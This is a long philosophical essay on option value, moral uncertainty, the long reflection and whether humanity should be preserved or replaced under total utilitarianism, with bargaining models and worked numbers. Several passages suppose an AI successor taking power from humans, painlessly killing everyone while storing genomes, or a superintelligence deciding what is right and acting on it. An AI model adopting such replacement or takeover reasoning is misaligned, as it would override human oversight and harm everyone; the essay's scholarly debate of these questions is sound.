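A civilization in the top left cell is wise enough to notice that its future is bad, coordinated enough to agree on a response and powerful enough to carry it out, so it would probably have fixed the problem already. The futures people fear most come from civilizations that are powerful but unwise or uncoordinated, which are in the other cells.

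Rozendal allows for some exceptions. A wise civilization might discover an unexpected reason to think the future would be better without it, or a small group of altruists might manage to end a terrible world. But if that were possible, a different small group could also end a wonderful world.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an essay on the EA Forum, makes the same objection by asking why a world would be so dystopian if its inhabitants could reflect carefully and agree to end it. The essay quotes the researcher Lukas Gloor on people who mostly accept suffering-focused ethics but have a credence of perhaps 1% to 20% in views that also value creating happiness. Some of them conclude that preventing extinction should be a top priority, because our descendants can study ethics and choose not to settle space if the suffering-focused views turn out to be right.

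Gloor replies that this plan follows suffering-focused ethics only when careful and compassionate people are in control, which is when it is least needed. Most of the suffering he expects comes from futures where something goes wrong before such people can act. The essay also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who describes two ways this could happen. People might settle distant stars before they have finished reflecting and then be too far apart to coordinate, or AI systems might permanently take power from humans.

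Gloor thinks option value has some worth. Even careful people may have some suffering left to prevent, and they might discover that failing to act would cause more suffering than acting. He thinks option value becomes highly relevant once someone's credence in the more optimistic views is reasonably large, but that it can't make a small credence decisive.

### How much the option is worth

Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept the objection but still give the option a positive value. They illustrate this with made-up numbers for the value of settling space. They assume an even chance that reflection would favor a suffering-focused view over a balanced one, and an even chance that the people in control will be good rather than indifferent.

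| | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused view | −100 | −10, or 0 if they hold back |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

If everybody settles space regardless, the average value is −3.75. Good people would hold back if the suffering-focused view were right, which raises the average to −1.25, so the option to hold back is worth 2.5. It would be worth 28.75 if indifferent people also held back whenever settling space was bad. The option is worth less than a tenth of that because indifferent people, who would do most of the harm, would not use it.

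In a separate model, they are 90% confident that the future's value lies between −0.9 and 0.9 on an arbitrary scale, and the option is worth 0.07. If the possible values followed a bell curve centered on zero, an option that people always used correctly would be worth about 0.22. On these assumptions, the imperfect option keeps roughly a third of its potential value, which is useful, but the estimate depends on guesses about people who may live millions of years from now.

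In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus (2025) argues that such guesses may be worthless. He cites Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of expert political forecasts declined toward chance within about five years. Arguments for preventing extinction often assume that people will have good lives for a hundred million years or more. Kruus thinks that if we know nothing about how good the distant future will be, we should treat good and bad futures as equally likely. The long-term future would then have an expected value of zero, and preventing extinction would matter only for its effects on people in the near term.

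But even slight knowledge can change the result. Kruus considers a program to prevent pandemics that might save 10^16 future years of life. Because this number is again so large, a 50.1% chance that those years are mostly good is enough for the program to beat leading global health charities on four of six cost estimates.

Kruus compares the future to a bet on a fair coin that pays a billion dollars on heads and costs a billion on tails. The bet is worth nothing on average, but it would be worth $500 million to someone who could see how the coin landed before deciding, since they would accept only on heads. Complete ignorance about the future's value can therefore make an option more valuable.

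The option is valuable only if people will judge the future better than chance. If they would refuse on tails with probability *t* and on heads with probability *h*, the chance to refuse is worth $500 million × (*t* − *h*). Someone who knows nothing about the distant future presumably doesn't know whether its inhabitants will be more likely to refuse bad futures than good ones, so the expected difference is zero and the option is worthless. But if we have even weak grounds for expecting them to judge better than chance, the option is valuable. *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, a forum post from March 2025, would count that expectation as another judgment call, meaning an intuition that the evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly undermines.

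### Ending a bad future and replacing humanity are different options

The objection so far concerns the option to end a bad future. The argument for postponing replacement relies on a different option, replacing humanity later if that turns out to be right. People can confuse the two options because humanity ends by choice in both.

A wise and kind civilization has little use for the first option, because its future isn't bad. But if total utilitarianism is true, even a wonderful human future is wasteful, so that civilization has a very good use for the option of replacing itself. It is also the kind of civilization most likely to discover this. So the option to replace humanity would be available to the civilization that might need it, in the top left cell of Rozendal's grid. Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly observe that option value is higher when we are mainly uncertain about morality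 than when we mainly doubt that future people will be altruistic.

The objection still has some force here, because people might learn that replacement is right and refuse to carry it out. MacAskill said at the symposium that what people want may conflict with what is best if the best outcome requires self-sacrifice from people alive or in power at the time. Replacement would require an extreme sacrifice, although Shiller's gradual version, in which each generation is smaller than the last, would require less of any one person.

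Suppose people are certain to find out whether replacement is right, and would carry it out with probability *m* if it is. Let *p* be someone's present credence that it is right, and let the correct choice be worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Replacing humanity now is worth *p*, while waiting is worth *p* × *m* + (1 − *p*). Waiting is better only if

*m* > (2*p* − 1)/*p*

Waiting is better if the chance that people would go through with replacement is above about 33% at *p* = 0.6, or about 89% at *p* = 0.9. A confident total utilitarian who thinks humans would never agree to end their species therefore has a reason to replace them before they can refuse. Option value gives her a reason to wait only if she trusts later people to choose replacement when they should.

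People could also make the opposite mistake and replace humanity without good evidence that they should. Keeping the question open requires every group that could replace humanity to hold back for as long as the inquiry lasts. The civilizations least likely to end a bad future are also the least likely to show this restraint. In those cases the original objection applies in full, because the choice that humanity was preserved to make carefully is made carelessly.

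The value of keeping an option open also depends on who will choose. A commenter on the forum essay argued that option value is most convincing to someone who will make the later choice themselves, and that humanity as a whole might choose the opposite of what that person would. Humans who control the future might, for instance, endorse harsh retribution or accept enormous risks of suffering for the sake of enormous benefits. The commenter imagined machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips but first reflect at length on whether to make them green or blue, which would not be very reassuring to anyone else.

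### What the argument protects

Option value gives us a reason to preserve whoever can find out what matters and act on it, whether or not they are human. At the symposium, MacAskill distinguished human extinction, which leaves no members of the human lineage (including descendant species and people who have become software), from total extinction, which leaves no intelligent life from Earth. Moorhouse put the chance of total extinction this century at much less than 1%, partly because he could hardly imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI survivors. In the *Discussion Thread* for the same debate, Owen Cotton-Barratt described futures in which "we" survive even if all humans die.

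Mogensen shares Bostrom's doubt that another species like us would evolve, so the option value argument protects humans well against a pandemic. It protects them much less against a successor that could continue the inquiry without them. Four cases show how far the survival of humans and the survival of the option can come apart:

| Case | Can anyone still learn and act? | Are there living humans? |
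|---|---|---|
| A wiser machine takes over the inquiry | Yes, if it cares about the answer | Only if it keeps them |
| Everyone becomes software | Yes, if the software reasons as well as people do | It depends on whether uploaded people count |
| A successor stores human genomes | Only the successor can | No |
| Humans survive without power | Humans can learn but not act | Yes |

**Uploading** means copying the structure of a brain into software that works the same way. If the copies can reason as well as the originals, they can continue the inquiry without biological humans. Brauner and Grosse-Holz warn that the values of digital minds could change very quickly, because the brain's physical structure would no longer limit them. The software also might not be conscious. Uploads would then describe pleasures that nobody felt, and there might be nobody left to notice. This is a reason to keep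 some biological humans until we know whether uploads are conscious, but not afterward.

**Stored genomes** would cost almost nothing to keep. A successor could put human DNA and a large library in a vault, painlessly kill everyone, and claim to have kept the option of bringing humans back. Rozendal's grid then applies to the successor, since the option exists only if the successor will be both able and willing to restore humans when it should. The restored children would also have to learn how to live from records and machines, because no adults would be left to teach them. But if the successor is reliable and the records are good, option value gives little reason to object. The stronger objection, that the successor killed eight billion people, comes from other moral views.

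**Humans without power** might discover exactly what is valuable and be unable to do anything about it. People in a human reserve would be in this position once a successor had turned everything outside into utilitronium. Someone who cares about preserving both humans and the option can't rely on the reserve, which would keep humans alive after the option was gone, or on the vault, which might keep the option open without any humans left.

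### Machines that study morality

The wiser machine is the most important case, because a good enough machine would hold the option better than humans do. In Bostrom's Milky Way example, the AI works out what is right and then does it, a proposal Bostrom calls "moral rightness". If the AI concluded that there are no suitable moral truths, it could fall back on what humanity would want after careful reflection, or shut itself down.

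Such a machine would be motivated to act on whatever it learned. It might also finish in a week an inquiry that would take people thousands of years. That speed would help someone who wants the right answer, but waiting for the answer might then keep humanity alive for only another week. Bostrom also considers a weaker goal, on which the machine does what humanity would want on reflection as long as this is morally permissible. Many moral theories would then leave humans many choices, but total utilitarianism permits only the best available outcome.

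Both versions need engineers to give the machine the right goal. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a superintelligence might become ethical even if nobody gave it the right goal. He starts with the familiar example of a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. That goal is too vague for anyone to program in full. It doesn't specify, for example, whether a paperclip counts if it is 20 nanometers long, or if it can never hold paper because all the paper and people have become paperclips. The machine would therefore have to learn what its goal is.

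Petersen argues that a machine could learn what its goals should be by using coherence as its standard of success. It would adjust its goals and beliefs until they fit together, without treating any of them as beyond revision, much as people do when they work out what they really want. Petersen offers this in reply to the objection that learning requires a standard, which would then seem to be the machine's real goal.

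A coherent planner has to cooperate with its future self. But a machine's software can be copied, split and merged, so its future self isn't sharply distinct from other agents that continue its projects. Petersen argues that this connection also extends back to the machine's designers, and from them to everyone else whose goals shaped theirs. The machine would then work out its own goal by trying to make sense of everybody's goals together, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

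The weakest step is the one from blurred boundaries between agents to equal concern for them. There is no sharp line between day and night, but we can still prefer one to the other. A machine could recognize that agents shade into one another and still care less about those further away. Petersen gives the argument only about a 30% chance of being right, because it depends on several plausible claims all being true.

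He also makes an exception for goals so simple that a machine would not need to learn them, such as making copies of one exactly specified paperclip. Hedonium, the case where humans would most want Petersen's argument to hold, could be a goal of this kind. If engineers specified a blissful arrangement of matter atom by atom and told a machine to make as many copies as possible, the machine would have no reason to check whether bliss is all that matters, and the argument would fail.

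An ethical machine wouldn't necessarily keep humans either. Petersen wants it to see that the boundaries between persons are not very important. The argument for replacement relies on a similar premise, that it doesn't matter who has the welfare. A machine that took everyone's goals seriously would give great weight to people's wish to live, but it might also count the goals of the far more numerous beings it could create. Whether humans survived would depend on what it concluded about those beings.

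### Why the inquiry might need humans

The best argument for keeping humans starts from how people learn about value. We know what pleasure and pain are like because we have felt them. We also know what it is like to prefer a hard truth to a comforting illusion, or to grieve for someone and not want the grief removed. These experiences are among the main evidence on whether pleasure is the only thing that makes a life good, and humans are the only beings we know of who both have them and can describe them in detail.

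If humans were extinct, a machine that had never felt anything could still read everything they had written about their lives, but it couldn't ask them new questions, and its most important questions might be ones nobody had thought of. It would also need to check that the state it planned to produce across the universe was what people meant by pleasure. The obvious test is to let some people experience that state and ask them about it.

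Humans could also usefully check the successor's conclusions, even if they were much worse judges. Suppose the prior probability that replacement is right is 0.6, and a machine that judges such questions correctly 95% of the time concludes that it is right. The chance that the machine is mistaken is about 3.4%. Now suppose a group of humans who are right only 80% of the time examines the question independently. If they agree with the machine, the chance of a mistake falls to 0.9%. If they disagree, it rises to 12%, which is a good reason to wait before doing something irreversible.

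This works only if human and machine errors are independent. Humans who had learned all their moral philosophy from the machine would add very little. Humans would also need the power to stop or delay their replacement, or their disagreement would change nothing. The argument therefore supports keeping humans who are alive, free to think for themselves and able to say no, rather than a reserve or a vault.

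How much the inquiry needs humans also depends on what morality is. If there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone wants, a sufficiently capable machine might find them without us. But if the question is what we would want after full reflection, the inquiry is about humans, who are also a source of evidence for it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suspect that the answer depends partly on human culture and the structure of the human brain, and therefore expect a human civilization to share more of our considered values than an alien one would. Several people who read their draft disagreed and thought their own values would not depend on anything specifically human.

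Moorhouse describes a similar disagreement in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. On a "humanity forever" view, a great future has to be recognizably human in its values, and a future run by AI successors might seem empty to us even if they reflected carefully and did nothing offensive. Supporters of a "worthy successor" think that a great future must differ radically from humanity today, perhaps even in who lives in it. The first view implies that a successor that replaced us would probably be trying to answer the wrong question, while the second implies that our insistence on human values might prevent it from finding the right answer.

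A total utilitarian could accept much of this and still keep very few humans. A few thousand might provide enough varied experience and independent judgment. They would also have an obvious conflict of interest when asked whether their own species should end, and natural selection has given them a fear of death that may reflect what helped their ancestors reproduce more than what is valuable. If a successor could create conscious beings with a much wider range of experience and no stake in the answer, their testimony might be better than ours. Once further testimony was very unlikely to change the conclusion, the inquiry would no longer be a reason to keep anyone alive.

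## Whether the protection lasts when moral opinion changes

Hedging and waiting protect humanity only while people doubt the total view. For each, the worked examples so far give a level of credence in that view at which the protection ends.

| Device | Credence at which humans lose protection | Assumptions behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, with every life on one scale | About 8 in 10^21 | Replacement creates 10^30 lives and kills 8 billion people, and presentism is the only rival |
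| Waiting to learn more | 98% | An even chance of learning the truth, a 1% risk of catastrophe, and equal stakes on both sides |
| Averaging rescaled scores | 99.99% | Each side's scores run from 0 to 1, and a 0.01% reserve scores 0.9 for humans |
| Bargaining over a 0.01% reserve | 99.99% | Delegates expect a lottery if talks fail, and no smaller reserve is possible |

The 98% comes from a model about hedonism. The same calculation applies to the total view if wrongly replacing humanity would waste as much as wrongly keeping it.

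All four figures are sensitive to their assumptions. But on any plausible assumptions, the lowest is far below the credence that anyone who takes the total view seriously would give it, so averaging on one scale doesn't even postpone replacement. Waiting is never worthwhile if it is too dangerous and teaches people too little. If a reserve is worth only as much to humans as its share of all resources, they lose it at 50% credence in the total view under rescaled averaging, and they can't bargain for one at all. A smaller reserve would raise both 99.99% figures, as long as humans could still live well on it.

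### How confident people could become

Suppose an argument for the total view is ten times as likely to survive scrutiny if the view is true as if it is false. Someone who starts out 50% confident in the view would be 91% confident after one such argument survived and 99% confident after two, so two would be enough to end the case for waiting. Reaching 99.99% would take four.

In practice the fourth argument would probably add much less than the first, because arguments for a moral theory tend to rely on the same intuitions. People's methods of moral reasoning could also be worthless, in which case their credence should have stayed at 50%. If the chance of that is one in a thousand, their credence can't exceed 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.5, or 99.95%, however many arguments they find. That is above the threshold for ending the wait but below the one for giving up a 0.01% reserve, so a careful civilization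 might stop waiting and still keep a reserve indefinitely.

One chance in a thousand may be too optimistic. In an interview reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill says that Aristotle was extremely intelligent and morally committed but still thought slavery was justified because it let some people have good things in life. A more recent essay from Forethought observes that the utopias of earlier generations tend to look dystopian to us, and predicts that our descendants will abhor any utopia we design.

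In a society that gives each theory seats in proportion to its supporters, the total view could also gain seats even if nobody learned anything new about morality. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that people with impartial, altruistic values may save more and have more children, so their share of wealth and population could grow. Total utilitarians are likely to fit this pattern. Digital minds could make the change much faster, since Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds with equal voting rights would soon be an enormous majority. If most of them believed in the total view because their designers did, the human side could lose nearly all its seats.

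### The long reflection

Philosophers who favor waiting call the period of inquiry the long reflection. In Ord's *The Precipice*, humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of an existential catastrophe is low and stays low. People then work out what they really want before taking bold steps they might be unable to reverse, such as letting everyone adopt new biological forms. They start working to achieve humanity's potential only after this reflection.

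MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years, or elsewhere a million. They would commit in advance only to things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as more knowledge, empathy and cooperation. AI systems would do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new kinds of experience for people to learn from, but humans would make the judgments, or hand them over very gradually. MacAskill says that simply telling an AI to find out what is right and do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do". If the debate did not produce a single answer, part of civilization could pursue art and flourishing while large parts of the rest pursued pure bliss, an arrangement that would resemble a human reserve.

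The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, objects that people can't put off irreversible change so easily. Many small choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and would amount to a world government. It would also change what people value, because they would get used to a static world of discussion and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the long reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it, and it might go on forever.

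Ord opposes running the world as one big country, and hopes for the fewest binding rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Keeping the question of replacement open might only require stopping anyone from killing humanity or converting other star systems, which is much less than stopping all irreversible change. But replacement could also happen through the process Hanson describes, in which each generation has fewer children and leaves more to machines until no humans remain, without anyone having decided on that. Preventing this could mean interfering in people's choices about whether to have children.

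Moral views differ on whether an endless reflection would be a disaster. Frick's delegates would get most of what they want if living humans never finished the debate, whereas total utilitarians would consider that one of the worst possible outcomes. People who simply want humanity to survive would have an incentive to prolong the debate by raising new questions.

The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* reports the related criticism that removing nearly all existential risk would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about space settlement, global government and cognitive enhancement. Those are the decisions people were supposed to postpone until they had reflected. If so, people can't make themselves safe before they start reflecting, and would have to give up some options for safety and accept some danger to keep others.

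Another danger is that whoever keeps the options open will stay in charge. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, describes "lock-in escape velocity", where a short period of entrenched power leads to a longer one. A world government with a mandate to prevent irreversible acts for a century could use that century to secure the next. The forum post *Why viatopia is important* explains MacAskill's more flexible alternative, a global constitutional convention that people extend whenever they discover more to think about, so they don't have to choose between 10,000 years and a million in advance. But a temporary government could also become permanent through a series of extensions that are each reasonable.

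### Whether people would converge on one view

In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to doubt that reflection would produce agreement. People with very different values now agree about health, wealth and freedom, but those goods are useful for almost any purpose, and the agreement may break down once people have plenty of them. Some agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

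According to the essay, any objective moral truths would probably seem weird and even alien to most people, who might avoid learning them, or learn them and not act on them. For example, someone might still buy their partner a birthday present while suspecting that, after countless years of reflection, they would no longer think the partner's interests especially important. If there are no objective moral truths, people who start from different points and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even if two people both became classical utilitarians, they would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what sort of brain or machine produces them most efficiently.

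Disagreement among utilitarians about which experience is best protects humans less than it seems to. They would all still have a use for Earth's matter, so in a moral parliament they could vote together to replace humanity and argue afterward about what to build. The disagreement gives each group a reason to wait, since it expects the others to waste the universe, but not a reason to leave humans a reserve.

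Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) explains why such disagreements could matter so much. It calls a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of a best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. In a toy model, a future's value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a single serious flaw is enough to ruin a future that is excellent in every other way. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, and one at the 75th percentile scores 0.034.

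The essay calls a moral view "fussy" if very few futures are mostly great by its standards. The total view is fussy for two reasons. An ideal civilization that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value it could have achieved, and one that spread everywhere would still lose most of the possible value if it filled the galaxies with the wrong kind of mind.

A total utilitarian therefore has a strong reason not to settle the future early, even if they think humans have no special claim to anything. Suppose today's designers would score 0.5 on each of the five factors, and a long inquiry would raise each score to 0.9. The value of the universe, which is the product of the scores, would rise almost twentyfold, from 0.03 to 0.59.

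### One bargain or many

A total utilitarian may want to postpone decisions about most of the universe, but protecting humanity requires a lasting commitment. A moral parliament that agrees to a 0.01% reserve when credence in the total view is 90% would refuse the same reserve at 99.999%, so a reserve that the parliament can always reconsider only postpones humanity's replacement. A parliament that meets only once could grant the reserve permanently, but it would have to settle everything else at the same meeting.

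Newberry and Ord discuss whether the parliament should settle an individual's lifetime of decisions in a single session or in separate ones. A single session lets delegates give way on decisions that matter less to them in return for ones that matter more, no matter when those decisions come up. It also avoids grouping decisions arbitrarily. But nobody can think through every future decision at once. Separate sessions are manageable, but can lead to a series of decisions that every theory considers worse than another available series. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense and convening the parliament when the options are fairly clear and the moral stakes aren't trivial. They leave open when the parliament may repeal its decisions.

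Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show how much can be lost by making decisions separately under the Nash rule. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of extinction or to help homeless people. She gives equal credence to total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters more, and common-sense morality, on which the killing matters more.

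| Jenny's choices | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny decides both questions together, under the rule she should let two people die and reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories. If she decides them separately, no compromise is possible on either question, and under the rule she should flip a coin for each. Her expected score is then 0 on both theories, and there is a one-in-four chance that she kills someone and neglects extinction risk, which is bad on both.

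Humans could face the same problem over time. Suppose people decide what to do with Earth this century and what to do with the other galaxies next century. The human side's best offer is to stop opposing utilitronium elsewhere in return for Earth. If this century's parliament can't bind the next one, that offer is worthless, and delegates have to vote on Earth by itself.

An early bargain might also be easier to reach. *Convergence and Compromise* points out that the Nash rule can give different results depending on when it is applied. While people are fairly poor, they may mostly want goods they can soon get enough of. Once they are very rich, they may only want more of the things they can never get enough of, such as longer lives or more territory. Humans who would be content with the Solar System now might later reject it.

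### Permanent protection and open options

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.9 in the total view and 0.1 in the human side, and further inquiry is certain to show her which is right. On each side's scale, the best outcome scores 1 and the worst 0. She could leave everything open until she knows the answer, then give the whole universe to the side that is right. She could immediately grant humans a permanent 0.01% reserve and turn the rest into utilitronium. Or she could guarantee humans the 0.01% and leave the rest open.

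In this table, her own average uses the scores of whichever theory turns out to be true, while delegates always use the scores of the theory they represent.

| Arrangement | Her average | Total view's delegates expect | Human side's delegates expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Permanent reserve, the rest utilitronium | 0.98991 | 0.9999 | 0.9 |
| Guaranteed reserve, the rest open | 0.99991 | 0.89991 | 0.91 |

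Delegates on both sides prefer the permanent deal to leaving everything open, because it insures them against losing the argument. The woman herself does better by leaving everything open, because she can then act on the truth. So bargaining and waiting recommend opposite things in the same case. (If the delegates on each side were sure that the inquiry would prove them right, both would want to wait, and one side would be disappointed.)

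She loses only about 0.01 by taking the permanent deal, and a small risk of catastrophe could easily outweigh that loss. With the earlier figures, an even chance of learning the truth and a 1% risk of catastrophe, waiting is worth 0.99 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.98991), or about 0.985, which is slightly less than the deal is worth. A good compromise makes waiting less valuable because the compromise already provides most of what matters on either theory.

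But this calculation assumes that people already know how to make the best utilitronium. If their current design is only a thirtieth as valuable as the best one, the permanent deal is worth about 0.12 to her, while waiting is worth about 0.55 if the inquiry would also reveal a better design. So she most needs to keep open the choice of how to use the other 99.99% of the universe, and a guaranteed reserve wouldn't prevent her from doing so.

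The guarantee raises the expectation of the human side's delegates from 0.1 to 0.91 and lowers that of the total view's delegates by 0.00009. The total view's delegates would still refuse it, since they gain nothing in return. But they would accept if it worked both ways, setting aside 1% of the universe for utilitronium even if the human side turned out to be right. They would then expect 0.90091, and the human side would lose almost nothing. Guaranteeing each side a minimum and leaving the rest open looks like the best way to combine the two devices.

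If the total view is true, such a guarantee still sacrifices some value, because nobody would ever be allowed to use two million galaxies (0.01% of the 20 billion within reach) for utilitronium. Guaranteeing only the Solar System would give up about one part in 10^22 of the accessible universe, but it would leave humans more exposed, since they would have nowhere to go when the Sun made Earth uninhabitable.

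Other compromises make the guarantee harder to repeal without making it permanent. People could require that ten inquiries, a thousand years apart, all reach the same conclusion before anyone took anything from the reserve. That would protect humans from a passing fashion in moral philosophy, but not from a lasting conviction. A rule that people may enlarge the reserve but never shrink it would protect humans too much, because every temporary fall in credence in the total view would permanently enlarge their share.

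### Keeping the bargain afterward

A permanent guarantee has to outlast the people who agreed to it and still hold when digital minds vastly outnumber humans and think much faster. As one way to achieve this, Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a large majority of digital minds who live very well and want to preserve the arrangement. These minds would also design later generations to want the same.

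People could instead build an AI to enforce the deal. The EA Forum post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* describes one whose goal is to enforce a constitution. People would store copies of it in several places and could reload the original to check whether later systems' goals had drifted. Consulting the original would be like asking Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, and the arrangement could work indefinitely. But the more reliably it worked, the harder it would be to correct a mistake in the constitution.

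Whether it would be *right* to enforce the bargain is a separate question. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether we would accept the same rules for humans in a similar situation. They also discuss the principle that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Under this principle, the fact that humans are biological can't by itself justify a reserve.

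Some protections pass this test. If a machine could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, governments would surely limit births, perhaps by requiring parents to set aside money for each child's needs. If people could copy themselves, a person and all their copies might have to share one vote. Similar rules could stop digital minds from overwhelming humans by numbers alone. These examples give less support to a reserve in which every human is far richer than the digital minds outside it.

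Designing minds to support human privileges is more troubling. Many people would object to parents who genetically engineered their children to be obedient. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences. Programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default, and they might be able to add respect for humans without causing inner conflict. The paper doesn't settle whether these differences make the practice acceptable.

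Even if it is, the practice would keep humans safe but make the results of the long reflection untrustworthy. Minds built to think that humans deserve a reserve would presumably say so when asked, so their agreement would be very weak evidence. If they made up most of the population, credence in the total view might stay low only because their designers had kept it low.

Someone who becomes convinced of total utilitarianism after the bargain is in much the same position as the woman who promised her aunt to keep the family house, except that the humans in the reserve, unlike the aunt, are still alive. If those humans gave up the other galaxies in exchange for safety, most people would think they had a right to what they were promised, but a total utilitarian would consider only the consequences of breaking the promise.

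### If the inquiry favors replacement

Suppose the long reflection ends after 10,000 years, and nearly everyone who took part is 99.999% sure that the total view is true. The inquiry was careful, humans took part freely, and replacing them would be painless.

One reason to accept the conclusion is that people waited in order to act on what they learned. If they would have rejected it whatever they learned, learning was not their reason for waiting. The conclusion may feel monstrous, but that feeling is weaker evidence than it appears if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that moral truths would probably seem alien to us. Humans would also be judging their own case. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once widely accepted similar claims of privilege, now discredited, as justification for oppressing other humans and abusing animals.

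But someone can accept the total view and still reject replacement, because the case for replacement also requires a duty to bring about the best outcome. If she is 99.999% sure of the total view but only 70% sure of that duty, her credence in total utilitarianism is about 70%, well below the thresholds above which waiting and a 0.01% reserve are no longer justified. People also keep their right not to be killed even if philosophers agree about what makes outcomes good. Williams would add that humans are entitled to be loyal to their own kind even when wiser judges disagree.

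Most people might also be unable to follow the inquiry, especially if machines had done much of the work. *Convergence and Compromise* compares the difficulty to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Someone might accept a surprising conclusion on trust and still have reason to refuse to die for it. These reasons for refusing are much weaker if people freely choose to be the last generation, since nobody is killed and those who can't follow the argument can ignore it.

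The remaining option is to treat what doubt is left as enough. Suppose humans ask only for the Solar System, about 10^−22 of the accessible universe, and this scores just 0.01 on the human side. If the two sides have equal say, keeping humans is better as long as

0.01 × (1 − *p*) > 10^−22 × *p*

where *p* is now credence in total utilitarianism as a whole. This holds until the doubt falls below about one part in 10^20. No honest inquiry could make people that certain, so on this scale humans would be safe for good. This does not help someone whose only remaining doubt concerns presentism, which shares a scale with the total view.

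Equal say also protects humans only while people treat the Solar System as part of one decision about the whole universe. They might convert the distant galaxies first and Earth last, which would give humans billions of years if they could survive the brightening Sun. But if people then decided about the Solar System separately, they would choose to turn it into utilitronium rather than leave all of it to humans as soon as their credence in total utilitarianism passed 50%.
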